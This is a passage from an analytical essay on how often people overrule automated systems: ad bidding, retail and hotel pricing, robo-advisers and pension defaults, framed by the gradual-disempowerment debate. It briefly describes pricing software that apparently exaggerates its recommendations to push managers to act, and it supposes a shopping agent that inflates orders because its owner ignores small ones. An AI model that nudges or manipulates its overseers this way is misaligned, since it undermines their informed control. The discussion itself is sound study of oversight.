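Suppose a firm sells garden chairs and will pay $20 in advertising per sale. In a simplified version of the system, the software multiplies $20 by its estimate of the chance that a click leads to a sale. It bids $3 for a searcher with a 15% chance of buying and 40 cents for one with a 2% chance. The firm can't override either bid, because the auction ends before anyone could review it. But the firm can change the target, exclude search terms, show ads only at certain times or pause the campaign, and some bidding strategies let it set a maximum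 bid. Most of these change the terms of the mandate. A pause is more like a kill switch, since it prevents further bids but doesn't refund earlier clicks.

Google's *About average daily budgets* explains that most campaigns can spend up to twice their average daily budget on any one day, and up to 30.4 times that budget in a month. If the chair firm's budget is $100 a day, its limits are $200 a day and $3,040 a month, so spending $190 on a busy Saturday is not an error. When total spending reaches the monthly limit, the campaign stops until the next month, according to Google's *Why daily costs might exceed your average daily budget*. This stop involves no human decision, just as none was involved when the payment system declined the household agent's $25 order.

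An advertiser can edit the budget at any time, but cutting it may not reduce the next day's spending. Suppose the firm cuts its daily budget from $100 to $50 with 15 days of the month left. Under Google's *About spending limits*, the campaign's target for the rest of the month is then 15 × $50 = $750, but it can spend up to $100 on any one day, as much as it spent on an average day before the cut.

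Google can also change how it applies a budget while the amount on the advertiser's screen stays the same. According to Wombatech's *Changes to Google Ads budget pacing for Ad Scheduling*, a copy of a Google help page, Google has paced campaigns since June 1, 2026 to spend the full monthly limit even if the advertiser shows ads only on certain days. Suppose the chair firm advertises on eight weekend days a month. If it previously spent about $100 on each of those days, or $800 a month, it could now spend up to $200 on each, or $1,600 a month, without anyone at the firm having made a decision.

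The firm could restore its old spending by halving its budget to $50. A record of budget changes would then show the owner lowering his cap, though he would only be undoing the effect of Google's change. If he did nothing, the record would show no change, even though his spending had doubled.

### When the platform removes a control

Until March 2025, advertisers could use Enhanced CPC (cost per click), in which they set a bid for each click and Google raised or lowered it according to how likely the click seemed to lead to a sale. Search Engine Land's *Google Ads to deprecate enhanced CPC for Search and Display Ads* calls it the lightest form of automated bidding, which let advertisers try automation without giving Google full control.

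Google first removed the option from Shopping campaigns, which advertise products from a shop's catalogue. It then closed the option to new Search and Display campaigns in October 2024 and ended it for existing ones in March 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Saying Goodbye To Enhanced CPC In March 2025* (2024). An advertising consultant quoted in Search Engine Land's *Google Ads to sunset Enhanced CPC on Shopping campaigns* had expected this because he thought Google was moving towards full automation. Google suggested that shops try either automated bidding towards a target return or Performance Max, a type of campaign in which advertisers can't set individual bids.

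According to Google's *Your guide to Smart Bidding*, campaigns whose advertisers ignored the change went back to manual bidding, not to full automation. In principle this gave the advertisers more control, since the software no longer adjusted their bids. But an advertiser who hadn't noticed the change probably wasn't reviewing bids either, so the bids would have stayed the same whatever happened to demand.

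Advertisers who moved to full automation can no longer change individual bids. Suppose a firm used to change five of its 50 search-term bids each month, a rate of 10%, and now has one target that it changes once a year. The number of changes has fallen from 60 a year to one, and the monthly rate for individual bids has fallen to zero. Neither drop is evidence that the firm has become less attentive. The one remaining change affects every bid, so it may matter more than the 60 did. Anthropic's auto mode creates the same problem for refusal rates.

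Advice from the platform can also reduce the number of changes advertisers make. Google recommends that advertisers who switch strategies monitor performance closely but minimise fluctuations while the bidding adjusts. Advertisers who follow this advice will make few changes in the first weeks, even if the results are disappointing. Google also earns money from the advertising its customers buy, so its claim that automated bidding works better is weaker evidence than an independent trial.

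Google's guidance shows what advertisers can change, but not how often they do. Researchers have measured overrides more directly in retail and hotels, where a manager sees the software's recommendation and the company records the price the manager chooses.

### Clearance prices at Zara

Firms have good reasons to keep people in charge of prices. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) mention a textbook whose price reached $23 million because algorithms were tracking competitors' prices. In another case, software priced thousands of products at £0.01, and many small sellers lost up to £100,000.

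Their own study concerns Zara's end-of-season sales, which usually last ten to twelve weeks. One manager for each country usually decides every week how far to cut the price of each clothing category. Managers traditionally cut a price when the stock would otherwise outlast the sale. They also cut prices to merge two categories, which left them with fewer prices to set.

The new system forecast demand and recommended the prices that would bring in the most revenue, even if some clothes remained unsold. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, it raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara then required managers in countries where it owned the shops to use the system, but let them overrule its prices. Franchise managers could choose whether to use it. The company expected managers to follow the recommendations willingly because their bonuses depended on revenue.

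The table shows what they did in the winter 2010 sale, which covered 56 countries.

| | Zara's own shops | Franchises |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |
| Override rate | 39.0% | 53.6% |

Managers often cut a price when the system had recommended leaving it alone. The median recommended reduction was zero, while the median reduction managers chose was about 20%. They were also more likely to override the system when stock was selling slowly. In Zara's own shops, each extra week the stock would last raised the probability of an override by about 0.9 percentage points.

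Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca conclude that managers were still following their old rule. If so, the high override rate doesn't mean that they judged each recommendation and found 39% or 54% of them wrong. It does show that they still knew how to set prices without the system and were willing to. Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens when people lose that ability.

A heavier workload affected the two groups differently. With one more category to price, managers of Zara's own shops became 2.6 percentage points more likely to overrule the system, while franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely to, though the evidence for the franchises is weaker. Managers of Zara's own shops may have coped with the extra work by going back to the old rule, and franchise managers by leaving more of it to the software.

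The recommendations that managers accepted are equally hard to interpret. The data don't show what price a manager had in mind before seeing the recommendation. The manager may have already planned the same price, changed their mind, or accepted the number without thinking about it.

Zara tried to reduce overrides by changing the information it showed managers. In summer 2011 it began to display revenue from the sale so far as a share of the initial stock's full-price value. This had no significant effect. A year later it added the manager's own figure from the same week of the previous year. The rate at which franchise managers followed the recommendations then rose by between nine and ten percentage points relative to the rate for managers of Zara's own shops.

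Adherence rose by about 15 points among the quarter of franchise managers who had followed the system least, and fell slightly among the quarter who had followed it most. Some of this difference may be regression to the mean, since people with unusually high or low rates in one period tend to be closer to average in the next. Zara also changed every manager's screen at the same time, so this wasn't a randomised experiment. Revenue improved along with adherence between 2010 and 2013, but the drop in overrides may not have caused the improvement.

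After these changes, the managers had the same power to overrule the system but used it less. If the comparison with last year helped them understand what the system was designed to achieve, they may have made better decisions without losing any control. But the override rate would also have fallen if they had simply deferred to the system because the new display was more persuasive.

Zara's override rates aren't exceptionally high. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite a consumer electronics company whose experts were still overriding an inventory system more than 80% of the time after a year.

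### Hotels where doing nothing keeps the old price

*Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) uses data from nine hotels that bought price recommendations from the same company. Most were resort hotels, and a typical one was family-run with about 50 rooms. The data cover about 14 months and include the recommended price, the actual price and the bookings for each room and arrival date.

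The recommended price for a given room and date changed about once a week, but managers changed the actual price only about every 35 days. When they did, they copied the recommendation exactly in 66.5% of price changes in the full sample and 84% in the main sample, which includes only cases where the previous price had also matched the recommendation. Managers therefore overrode the recommendation in 33.5% of price changes in the full sample and 16% in the main sample.

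These rates leave out all the days on which the manager did nothing. Garcia and colleagues also looked at cases in the main sample where the recommendation had moved by at least 10% since the last price change. On average across the hotels, managers changed the price on about 14.3% of such days and copied the recommendation in 95% of those changes. For every 1,000 occasions, that works out roughly as follows:

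| What the manager did that day | Occasions |
|---|---|
| Copied the recommended price | 136 |
| Set a different price | 7 |
| Left the old price in place | 857 |

When managers changed a price, they overruled the software in 7 of 143 cases (5%). If leaving the old price in place also counts as overruling it, the figure rises to 864 of 1,000 cases (86%). The second figure includes some recommendations that managers accepted later, because the same recommendation can stay on the screen for many days. Even so, the override rate here depends more on how an override is defined than on what the managers did.

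The default matters because the software's price doesn't take effect if a hotel manager is too busy to look, whereas under a spending mandate the agent's order goes through unless the household owner stops it. An override rate from a system that only recommends therefore can't predict the rate for an agent that acts by default. Zalando, an online fashion retailer that Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues studied, is closer to the household's situation, because algorithms set most of its prices and managers monitor them and can step in.

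Garcia and colleagues also found signs that the recommendations were exaggerated. When managers set a price themselves, they moved it by only about 0.7% for each 1% change in the recommendation. The researchers explain this with a model in which changing a price takes effort for the manager but not for the software. The software's designer therefore wants prices to change more often than the manager does, and can prompt the manager to act by recommending larger changes than it thinks best. Using this model, the researchers estimate that recommended changes are exaggerated by about 20%, so if the software's information justified a 5% increase, it would recommend 6%.

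In the model, managers know about the exaggeration and allow for it when they set prices themselves. But they usually copy the recommendation to save time, exaggeration included. The researchers inferred this from prices, without access to the algorithm. If they are right, the recommendations depend partly on how people supervise the software. A shopping agent would be doing something similar if it proposed a large order because its owner ignored small ones.

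In the model, the existing arrangement reduced the losses from wrong prices by only 1% to 3% compared with never changing a price. Letting the software set every price would have reduced them by 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel. About 80% of the gain would have come from changing prices more often. The managers had valuable knowledge that the software lacked, but using it took so much effort that they rarely did.

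These are estimates from a model, and no hotel in the study tried full automation. The data came from an anonymous corporate sponsor that sells price recommendations to hundreds of hotels, and the researchers chose hotels with substantial experience with the system. If the estimates are right, though, they support part of the gradual-disempowerment argument, because a hotel would earn more if it stopped asking its manager, even though the manager knew more about the right price than the software did.

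Some arrangements fall between these two. Garcia and colleagues note that some pricing companies let the algorithm change prices by itself within an agreed range and ask for a person's approval only outside it. This resembles a spending mandate with a cap. As with Anthropic's auto mode, the manager might reject a larger share of the few prices that still needed his approval.

### Do overrides raise profits?

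Two field experiments on spare-parts retailers had opposite results. In Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), a retailer of car parts tested what happened when its merchants, the employees responsible for its products, could override a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average, but raised it for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones.

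One plausible explanation is that a tool has less past data on a growing product, so a merchant's own knowledge adds more. The retailer could then keep overrides for growing products and abolish the rest, which would lower its override rate without losing the human decisions that helped.

In the second experiment, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025), Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele let merchants change the forecasts that an inventory algorithm uses. Allowing these changes raised profitability by 4.92% on average compared with automation alone. Their *Web Appendix* lists 17,476 products and 24 merchants. Only 521 of the products (3%) were in their growth stage, so a larger share of new products probably doesn't explain why the result was better than in the first experiment.

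The stage at which people intervened may explain it. A merchant who expects a local increase in demand can raise the forecast and still let the algorithm calculate how much stock to buy. If he overrides the final decision, he has to calculate that himself. This fits the view of the buyer as someone who sets policy. But the two experiments also differed in other ways, so they don't prove that changing inputs is better than overriding decisions.

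*Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2010) compared automatic order recommendations with managers' actual orders for 19,417 combinations of product and shop in five shops of one supermarket chain. The managers regularly moved orders from busy days to earlier, quieter ones. The researchers think these changes added value because the managers took account of the work of handling goods in the shop and the benefits of presenting them better, which were not part of the system's calculations.

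Such an override can change very little about what a shop buys. If the manager orders Saturday's tinned tomatoes on Thursday, he has changed the system's order on record, but the shop gets the same tomatoes two days earlier. Counting each change would therefore exaggerate how often he disagreed about what to buy, though it would correctly show that he controlled the timing.

Results are also mixed for sales forecasts, which firms use to decide how much to order. *Forecast value added in demand planning* combined data on about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Human adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. People did better when they lowered a forecast, particularly by a large amount, than when they raised it.

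An override that lowers profits still proves that somebody had the power to decide. The car-parts merchants' overrides reduced profits by 5.77%, so their decisions had an effect. But the overrides don't show that the merchants used this power well, or that the company was in control in the sense that matters for a spending mandate. The company is the owner, because its money is at stake, and the merchants are its employees. If the software makes the decision that the company would want and a merchant reverses it, the override diverges from the company's wishes.

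Profit is a reasonable measure of whether an employee's override served the firm, but savings don't show whether a consumer's decision to overrule his household's agent was right for him. He may spend more than necessary on a detergent he likes, and nobody else can say that he should have wanted the cheaper one.

Competition gives a retailer that loses 5.77% from overrides a reason to abolish them, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect, but it gives one that gains 4.92% from its merchants' adjustments a reason to keep the merchants. The pressure to remove human decisions could grow as the software improves, though these experiments don't suggest that human involvement always hurts a firm.

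People may also need time to start using a power. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes an experiment at a pharmacy chain in which local managers received authority to set prices but began to use it only after two months. A six-week trial would have shown almost no use, and the company might have concluded that the managers didn't want the authority. Many mandates for shopping agents are only a few months old, so early override rates could mislead in the same way.

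### Small changes that make people accept an algorithm

Some overrides may affect how people feel about a system more than what the system does. The psychologists Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey first showed that people often avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it outperforms them. In later experiments, they tested whether giving people some control would reduce this aversion. Participants forecast outcomes such as students' test scores and earned more if they were accurate. They could choose to use their own forecasts or an imperfect algorithm's.

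Participants were much more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and the size of the adjustment allowed made little difference. They also performed better when they could make adjustments, because more of them used the algorithm.

This result is encouraging for a firm that wants its staff to use good software, but it complicates measuring human control. If a company let its managers change each recommended price by up to 2%, they might do so every day and feel responsible for the prices. The override rate would be close to 100%, even though the algorithm would determine at least 98% of every price. Yan's participants likewise reported a strong sense of control even under the permission design that protected them least.

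The size of each override helps to identify this problem. When managers in Zara's own shops overrode the recommended price, they changed it by about 30% on average. This figure comes from dividing the average difference across all decisions, 11.6%, by the 39% of cases in which managers didn't follow the recommendation exactly. The same calculation gives 32% for the franchises. A manager who sets a price of €14 instead of the recommended €20 has clearly made his own decision, even if the software's price would have earned more.

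## How often do investors overrule or leave a robo-adviser?

A robo-adviser is software that chooses investments for a client and usually makes the trades too. Clients rarely leave one. *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024) found that fewer than 5% of clients a year quit the service of the American fund company Vanguard, then the world's largest robo-adviser. There is much less evidence on how often clients who stay overrule the software.

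Clients give a robo-adviser standing authority to invest their money within limits. This isn't spending in the ordinary sense, because they still own whatever the software buys, but it involves far more money than a household agent handles. Clients in the Vanguard study had a median of about $408,000 with the company just before they signed up.

### How a robo-adviser rebalances a portfolio

A new client answers a questionnaire on topics such as age, goals and risk tolerance. The software uses the answers to set a target allocation, such as 60% shares and 40% bonds. As prices move, the portfolio drifts from this target, and the software trades to restore it once the drift passes a threshold.

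Suppose the client invests $10,000 on these terms and the threshold is five percentage points. Share prices rise 25% and bond prices don't change. He now has $7,500 in shares and $4,000 in bonds, so shares make up 65.2% of the total. The software sells $600 of shares and buys bonds with the money, leaving him with $6,900 in shares and $4,600 in bonds.

Then shares fall by 30%. His are now worth $4,830, or 51.2% of the portfolio, so the software buys another $828 worth. He agreed to this, but he may be very reluctant to buy shares that week.

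Vanguard's service works under a standing mandate. It checks each portfolio every quarter and trades if the allocation has moved substantially from the target. Other services propose a trade and wait for the client to approve it. If the client is on holiday and sees no messages, Vanguard's service still makes the trade, while the others do not. A client who stops a trade is therefore overriding the service only if it has a standing mandate.

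Depending on the service, a client can overrule the software in several ways:

- He can change his risk level, say from 60% shares to 40%. This alters the terms of every later trade, as the household owner did when he lowered his weekly cap.
- He can trade by hand. This overrides one decision, but if the target stays the same, the software may reverse his trade at the next rebalancing.
- He can switch off automatic rebalancing, which amounts to pausing the mandate.
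- He can withdraw some of the money, though he may only need a new roof.
- He can close the account or leave the advice service, which is a revocation.

Rossi and Utkus could calculate a revocation rate but not an override rate. Vanguard's clients could ask an adviser to change their positions, but the data didn't record these requests, and the researchers had only anecdotal evidence that they were rare.

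Clients also can't object to a change they don't know about. According to the SEC (2023), Betterment, another American robo-adviser, failed to disclose a change in how often its software scanned clients' accounts for ways to reduce their tax. This was one of several misstatements and omissions between 2016 and 2019, and Betterment agreed to pay a $9 million penalty. If few clients switched the feature off in those years, that would be weak evidence that they would have accepted the change had they known.

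### Services that ask first

*The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2018) studies a tool that an Indian stockbroker introduced in July 2015. The tool takes the shares a client already owns, adds up to 15 others and calculates how much of each to hold. The client can then carry out all the trades with one click. By default, the tool looks for the best expected return relative to risk. Clients can instead specify the risk or return they want, but did so in fewer than 5% of cases.

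It is hard to tell how many clients accepted the tool's proposals. Among those who held shares in one or two companies, about 38% held more companies after using the tool and about 5% held fewer. The others may have rejected the proposal or accepted one that changed the amounts without changing the number of companies. The median client used the tool once, but not returning to it didn't revoke anything, because the tool had no authority to trade after the client closed the page.

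*Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2024) follows a French robo-adviser that comes closer to a continuing relationship with its clients. A large asset manager added the service to employee savings plans in August 2017. When a client's portfolio drifts too far from its target, the service sends an email asking the client to log in and rebalance, which the client is free to ignore.

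Bianchi and Brière measured the effect of the e-mail alerts by comparing subscribers who received them with people who had started signing up but never subscribed. They calculated when the second group would have received alerts. An alert reduced the gap between the actual and target share of equities by 4.6 percentage points, when the average gap was 6.2. This is a considerable effect, but an average reduction doesn't show what proportion of clients followed the advice.

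Keeping the final decision cost these clients very little. Bianchi and Brière estimate that automatic rebalancing would have raised returns by about 0.025% a year, or roughly €3 on the median balance of €12,918. In the hotel study, by contrast, full automation looked much more profitable than leaving the manager in charge. A portfolio that is a few points off target for a month loses little on average, while a hotel that charges the wrong price for a month can lose many bookings. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to create pressure to remove human approval, but that pressure may be weak where delay loses little money.

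Most people who reject a robo-adviser do so before giving it a mandate they could revoke. By November 2018, 189,918 French employees had begun signing up and 14,635 (less than 8%) had subscribed. Employees pay for the service themselves, so some may have objected only to the price. At Vanguard, 31% of the 319,147 people who had considered the service joined it. People who dislike handing over decisions probably drop out at this stage, so the remaining clients would overrule the software less often than the public would, even if it were as bad as people feared.

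### Attention after signing up

In the month Vanguard's service took over, clients logged in on about five more days than before and spent an extra 90 minutes on the website. After six months, they began logging in on fewer days than they had before joining. Nearly three years in, they were logging in on 1.5 fewer days a month, compared with an average of 4.3 days for investors without the service. Their time on the site had fallen by half an hour a month.

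Clients continued to open the mobile app more often than before, but only briefly. Rossi and Utkus think clients first checked what the software was doing, came to trust it, and then mostly looked at their balance. A balance shows whether the portfolio has gained or lost money, but not whether the software has bought something the client would have rejected.

Attention rose in the French plans, where subscribers visited the website 0.3 more times per month, compared with an average of one visit. The increase lasted beyond the sign-up period. The contrast with Vanguard may be because the French service needed subscribers' approval and Vanguard's didn't, but the two groups were also very different. Vanguard's clients had managed their own investments and so had more activity to give up, whereas many French employees had probably paid their savings plan little attention.

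Vanguard's clients were also paying partly to spend less time on their investments. Rossi and Utkus value the six hours a year that each client saved at roughly $450. Clients who spent less time may also have caught a smaller share of the adviser's mistakes, but login records can't be used to check this.

### Who leaves, and why

Vanguard's exit rates differed considerably between groups. The table's last column converts the share of clients remaining after four years into a yearly exit rate, assuming clients left at a steady pace.

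| Client's assets in the service | Human adviser | Remaining after four years | Exits per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $500,000 | None of his own | 76% | about 7% |
| $500,000 to $1 million | His own | 83% | about 5% |
| $1 million to $5 million | His own, more experienced and with fewer clients | almost 90% | about 3% |

Rossi and Utkus attribute the differences between the groups largely to contact with a human adviser. Wealth doesn't seem to explain them, because among clients who received the same level of service, the richer ones were more likely to leave.

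Stronger evidence for this comes from clients with their own advisers. *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2025) studied a service that assigned these advisers based on who had time, which made the assignment close to random. It rated each adviser by how many other clients the adviser kept. The algorithm managed the money in every case, and the choice of adviser made no significant difference to portfolios or returns. But clients assigned to advisers with good retention records left less often. An earlier version, *Algorithm Aversion* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2023), put the reduction at about 23% in calm markets.

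So owners revoked the same kind of mandate at different rates depending on who answered their questions. This makes it hard to read a low revocation rate as approval of the software. A low rate might still reflect good control if the better advisers helped clients understand what they had agreed to, and Greig and colleagues find some evidence of this. In their model, an adviser with a good retention record gives a new client as much confidence as about 20 years of performance data would, compared with 12 years for other advisers.

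The larger benefit in the model is ongoing and doesn't depend on returns. Clients value it as much as an extra 0.3% a year, and it may be reassurance or simply the pleasure of having someone to talk to. Lower exit rates were worth about 0.26% of client assets to the firm, so a provider has good reason to invest in reassurance whether or not its software merits clients' trust. The same would apply to a company that gave its shopping agent a friendly support line.

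Exit surveys give some idea of why people left. Clients leaving the advisers with poor retention more often wrote that they wanted to manage their own money or disagreed with the service's method, while clients leaving the others more often mentioned the cost. Those who left the advisers with poor retention were also 50% more likely to keep their money with the same company and invest it themselves.

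These people dismissed the agent and went back to managing their own investments, which the gradual-disempowerment argument suggests will become difficult. They were unusually well placed to do so, since the average client was 64 and had been with Vanguard for about 15 years, most of them presumably spent choosing investments without the service. Someone who has used a robo-adviser since their first job would have less investing experience to draw on, and the data, which end in 2018, contain few such people.

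What investors say about leaving is weaker evidence than what they do, because a client can be open to a change for years without making one. According to RIA Intel's *A Vanguard Paper That Financial Advisors Will Love to Read*, Vanguard asked 1,500 investors in July 2021 whether they would consider switching. More than 90% of those with a human adviser would not consider moving to a robo-adviser, while users of digital-only services were open to a change.

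### Falling markets

Clients leave and refuse advice more often when they are losing money. In the French plans, they were significantly less likely to follow recommendations from October to December 2018 and in February and March 2020, when share prices fell. At Vanguard, advisers differed most in how well they kept clients after poor returns. Those who kept more clients had met them more often in normal times, while the others increased contact only after the losses, when it did little to prevent departures. Newer clients reacted more strongly to bad results than experienced ones.

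The benign view of automation predicts stronger reactions after bad results and among newer clients. But the software made no mistake in March 2020. Share prices fell because of the pandemic, and the robo-adviser recommended what the client's own target implied, as it did with the $828 purchase. The clients were responding to a bad outcome, which doesn't show that they would notice a bad decision. They might be slow to notice one in a year when share prices rose.

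A client who refuses a purchase in a falling market can be making a sensible correction. The questionnaire asked him how much risk he could accept before he had lost anything, and he may have found out in March 2020 that his answer was wrong. If so, the purchase diverged from what he wanted, although it followed his instructions. He may also have panicked and regretted it by the summer, or been too busy with the pandemic to read the email. In a service that needs his approval, all of these have the same visible result, a portfolio that stays off target.

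### Showing the tax bill before a change

Providers can influence how often clients overrule them by changing a single screen. Betterment's *How Tax Impact Preview Works* explains that clients who ask to withdraw money or change their allocation see an estimate of the tax before they confirm. Two weeks before the full release in 2014, the company gave the feature to half its customers, who made 14.3% fewer allocation changes, according to RIABiz's *Betterment's bad news play at getting in good with RIAs and investors* (2014).

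Betterment saw this as protection. InvestmentNews' *Robos using tax alpha to distinguish themselves* (2014) quotes its product manager as saying that customers adjusted their allocations without realising how much trading this caused, and that the preview might make them pause. Customers do owe the tax, and without the preview many would learn of it only the following year. A customer who drops a change because he now knows its cost arguably has more control than before.

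But the preview also makes it harder for an owner to overrule the software, because it shows him the tax on a sale but not what he could save or lose by selling. Suppose the client from the earlier example has $6,900 in shares and $4,600 in bonds when he loses his job. To reduce his shares to 40%, he has to sell $2,300 of them. A fifth of that is profit, so at a tax rate of 15% he would owe $69, which the preview shows. It doesn't show that selling would save him $690 if shares then fell by 30%, or make him miss a gain of the same size if they rose by 30%.

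The 14.3% is the company's own figure from a short trial, and it isn't enough to tell which reading is right. Comparing customers who were shown a large tax bill with those who were shown zero could help. If the preview works by informing people, it should discourage the first group and have almost no effect on the second. If customers shown zero also made fewer changes, the extra step itself was probably putting them off. It would also help to know how many customers made the same change a month later.

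Delay can be another obstacle. Outside financial advisers can use Betterment's platform to manage their clients' money, and Betterment's *Tax Smart Transition Features Disclosure* warns them that a rebalancing they order may not happen immediately or within any particular period. There is therefore no guaranteed limit on the time between an adviser's decision to override and the resulting trades. This delay could matter much more in a volatile month like March 2020 than in a calm one.

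### Clients who disappear from the data

Providers know most about the clients who stay. Rossi and Utkus counted exits from the day of enrolment, but their figures on portfolio changes cover only clients who stayed for at least six months. Someone who hated his new allocation and left in the second month is therefore counted in the exit rate but not in the portfolio figures.

Leaving out clients who have quit would also distort override rates. A provider with 1,000 clients might lose 50 during the year, each after overruling the software four times. If the other 950 overrule it 190 times in total, there are 390 overrides, or 0.39 per client. Counting only the clients who remain at the end of the year gives 0.2, about half the true figure, because it excludes the people who overruled the software most often.

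The researchers also had ties to the companies they studied. Utkus worked at Vanguard until 2020 and Greig works there now, while Brière works for Amundi, whose savings plans supplied the French data. Few outsiders could get such records. The records don't follow clients who take their money elsewhere, so a client who moves to a rival robo-adviser looks the same as one who starts choosing their own funds at another broker.

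## Why do automatic-enrolment defaults in retirement saving last?

Unlike clients of a robo-adviser, employees under automatic enrolment don't ask for the service. Their employer puts them into a pension plan unless they opt out, and roughly nine in ten stay in. Some want to save this way. Others stay because leaving takes effort, they keep putting it off, they aren't paying attention or they take the default as advice. Saving also lasts less well than early opt-out rates suggest, because people change jobs, withdraw their money and decline later contribution increases.

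### What happens if an employee does nothing

Suppose a woman on $40,000 a year starts a job with a 401(k), the usual American workplace retirement account. Her employer has set four defaults:

- Automatic enrolment puts her in the plan.
- The default contribution rate, such as 3%, sets how much of her pay goes into it ($1,200 in the first year).
- The default fund determines how the plan invests the money. It is usually a target-date fund, a mix of shares and bonds that becomes more cautious as her expected retirement approaches.
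- Automatic escalation raises her contribution rate, typically by one percentage point a year, until it reaches a cap.

She can change any of these. Stopping her contributions would be close to a revocation, while refusing one year's increase would be closer to an override. Her employer may also match part of her contributions, but she may have to stay several years before that money is fully hers, which is called vesting.

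These defaults are now common in the United States. Vanguard's *How America Saves* (2026) reports that 61% of the plans the company administers enrolled employees automatically in 2025, and 71% of those also raised contributions every year. The default contribution rate was 3% in about a third of the automatic plans and at least 6% in nearly another third. The default investment was a target-date fund in 98% of the automatic plans.

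*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) compared employees hired by a large American company before and after it introduced automatic enrolment. Participation was significantly higher among those hired afterwards. A substantial fraction of the savers in that group also kept both the default contribution rate and the default fund, a combination that few in the earlier group had picked. This difference suggests that the default influenced people's choices rather than merely prompting them to do what they already wanted.

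*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) makes the same kind of comparison at nine firms that introduced automatic policies between 2005 and 2011. At Firm A, automatic enrolment raised the share of employees contributing in their fourth month by 72 percentage points, and the share contributing at exactly the default rate, 2% of pay, by 68 points. Nearly all the additional savers had therefore accepted the rate their employer chose.

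### How many people opt out

British employers must enrol employees who are between 22 and State Pension age and earn over £10,000 a year. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Automatic enrolment* (2026) found that participation among eligible private-sector staff rose from just over 40% in 2012, when the policy began, to 89% in 2024.

The share of new savers who opt out has been volatile in recent years, but was around 8–10% for the last couple of years covered by the Department for Work and Pensions' *Workplace pension participation and savings trends of eligible employees* (2025). Pensions Age's *AE-eligible workplace pension participation reaches 90%; opt-out rates edge higher* (2026) reports that it has since risen to 11–12%. One pensions consultant quoted there thinks the cost of living may be forcing people to put immediate needs first. If so, the increase doesn't mean that more people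 dislike the pension itself.

The same article puts participation among all eligible private- and public-sector employees at 90% in 2025. The remaining 10% is close to the opt-out rate but differs from it because it includes people who opted out in earlier years and still aren't saving. This year's opt-out rate covers only new savers.

People can also stop saving later, and the Department for Work and Pensions found that under 1% of active savers did so each quarter. Even at 1% a quarter, a third would have stopped within ten years if nobody started again. In practice many do start again, because a new employer has to enrol them if they are eligible.

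Vanguard estimates that 94% of American employees in automatic-enrolment plans were contributing in 2025, compared with 64% in plans they had to join themselves. The other 6% had either opted out at the start or stopped contributing later.

Savers intervene even less in how the plan invests their money. Only 1% of those with everything in a single target-date fund made a trade in 2025. But a target-date fund adjusts its mix of shares and bonds so that its owner doesn't have to. Savers may never trade because they understand and like the fund, or because they have forgotten they own it.

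### Why an early opt-out rate misleads

Employees who accept the first contribution may refuse a later increase. An earlier study by Benartzi, Peleg and Thaler put acceptance of automatic escalation at about 85%, but most of its data ended before the first increase was due. It therefore counted people who opted out in advance but missed those who waited until just before their take-home pay fell.

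Choi and colleagues instead checked whether contributions had risen on the date each increase was due. Across 21 plans, an average of 43% of the employees still at the firm got the first contribution increase, 36% the second and 29% the third.

Some of the others had no increase to refuse because they already contributed at or above the cap. At one firm, only 17% of employees got the first increase, but 43% of those below the cap did. At two other firms, the cap explained almost none of the low rate, since only 31% of employees below it got the increase. Acceptance was higher in plans run by Vanguard, at 60% to 63% over the first three years.

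The administrator's software can also affect the opt-out count. Voya and Empower, two large administrators, automatically remove an employee from the escalation programme when she changes her contribution rate. Someone who raises her rate from 3% to 6% could therefore look as though she had rejected higher contributions. Vanguard instead asks whether she wants to stay in the programme and preselects her previous answer.

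Many employees leave the firm before any of this happens. Of new employees in Vanguard plans with automatic features, 29% had left within a year and 52% within three. Suppose a firm with the same turnover hires 1,000 people, and 100 of them opt out at the start. After three years, 480 are still there. If 29% of those get the third increase, it reaches 139 people, about 14% of the original 1,000. More than half of the other 861 missed it because they had left the firm, and the firm could still truthfully report an opt-out rate of 10%.

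Employees who left the firms that Choi and colleagues studied cashed out 42% of the money in their accounts, though not all of them chose to. Employers could close accounts holding less than $1,000 and send the saver a cheque without asking, and almost all the money in these accounts left the retirement system. In accounts just above $1,000, where the saver's consent mattered more, about half the money left.

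Vanguard reports a much better result, with 83% of participants who had left their employers keeping their savings invested for retirement in 2025. That figure covers anyone who left in 2025 or earlier and still had money to withdraw, so it excludes a person who emptied her account in 2023 but can count someone who left her account alone year after year. This probably explains part of the gap. Vanguard's savers may also have larger balances, which people are less likely to cash out.

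Choi and colleagues combined all of this into one number for each employee. They calculated what the employee's contributions would have grown to at a constant 5% return, subtracted withdrawals, and found the steady contribution rate that would have left the same amount. Suppose the woman on $40,000 contributes 4% of her pay and her employer adds 2%. If she keeps everything, her rate is 6%. If she leaves before her employer's share vests, it is 4%, and if she then cashes out 40% of what remains, it is 2.4%.

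Extrapolating from the first year of employment, with 85% of employees accepting escalation, suggested that automatic policies raised saving by 2.6% of income. After accounting for later choices, vesting and withdrawals, the estimated increase was 0.6%. The sample of nine firms is small, and the calculation assumes that people repeat the same behaviour in every later job. But the estimates remained far below those from the first-year extrapolation when the researchers used Vanguard's data, in which more employees accepted escalation.

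### Five reasons for staying

The woman who is still contributing 3% a year later might have any of these reasons, and they differ in how much her staying tells us about consent:

- She wants to save 3% in this fund. Her staying is consent in the ordinary sense.
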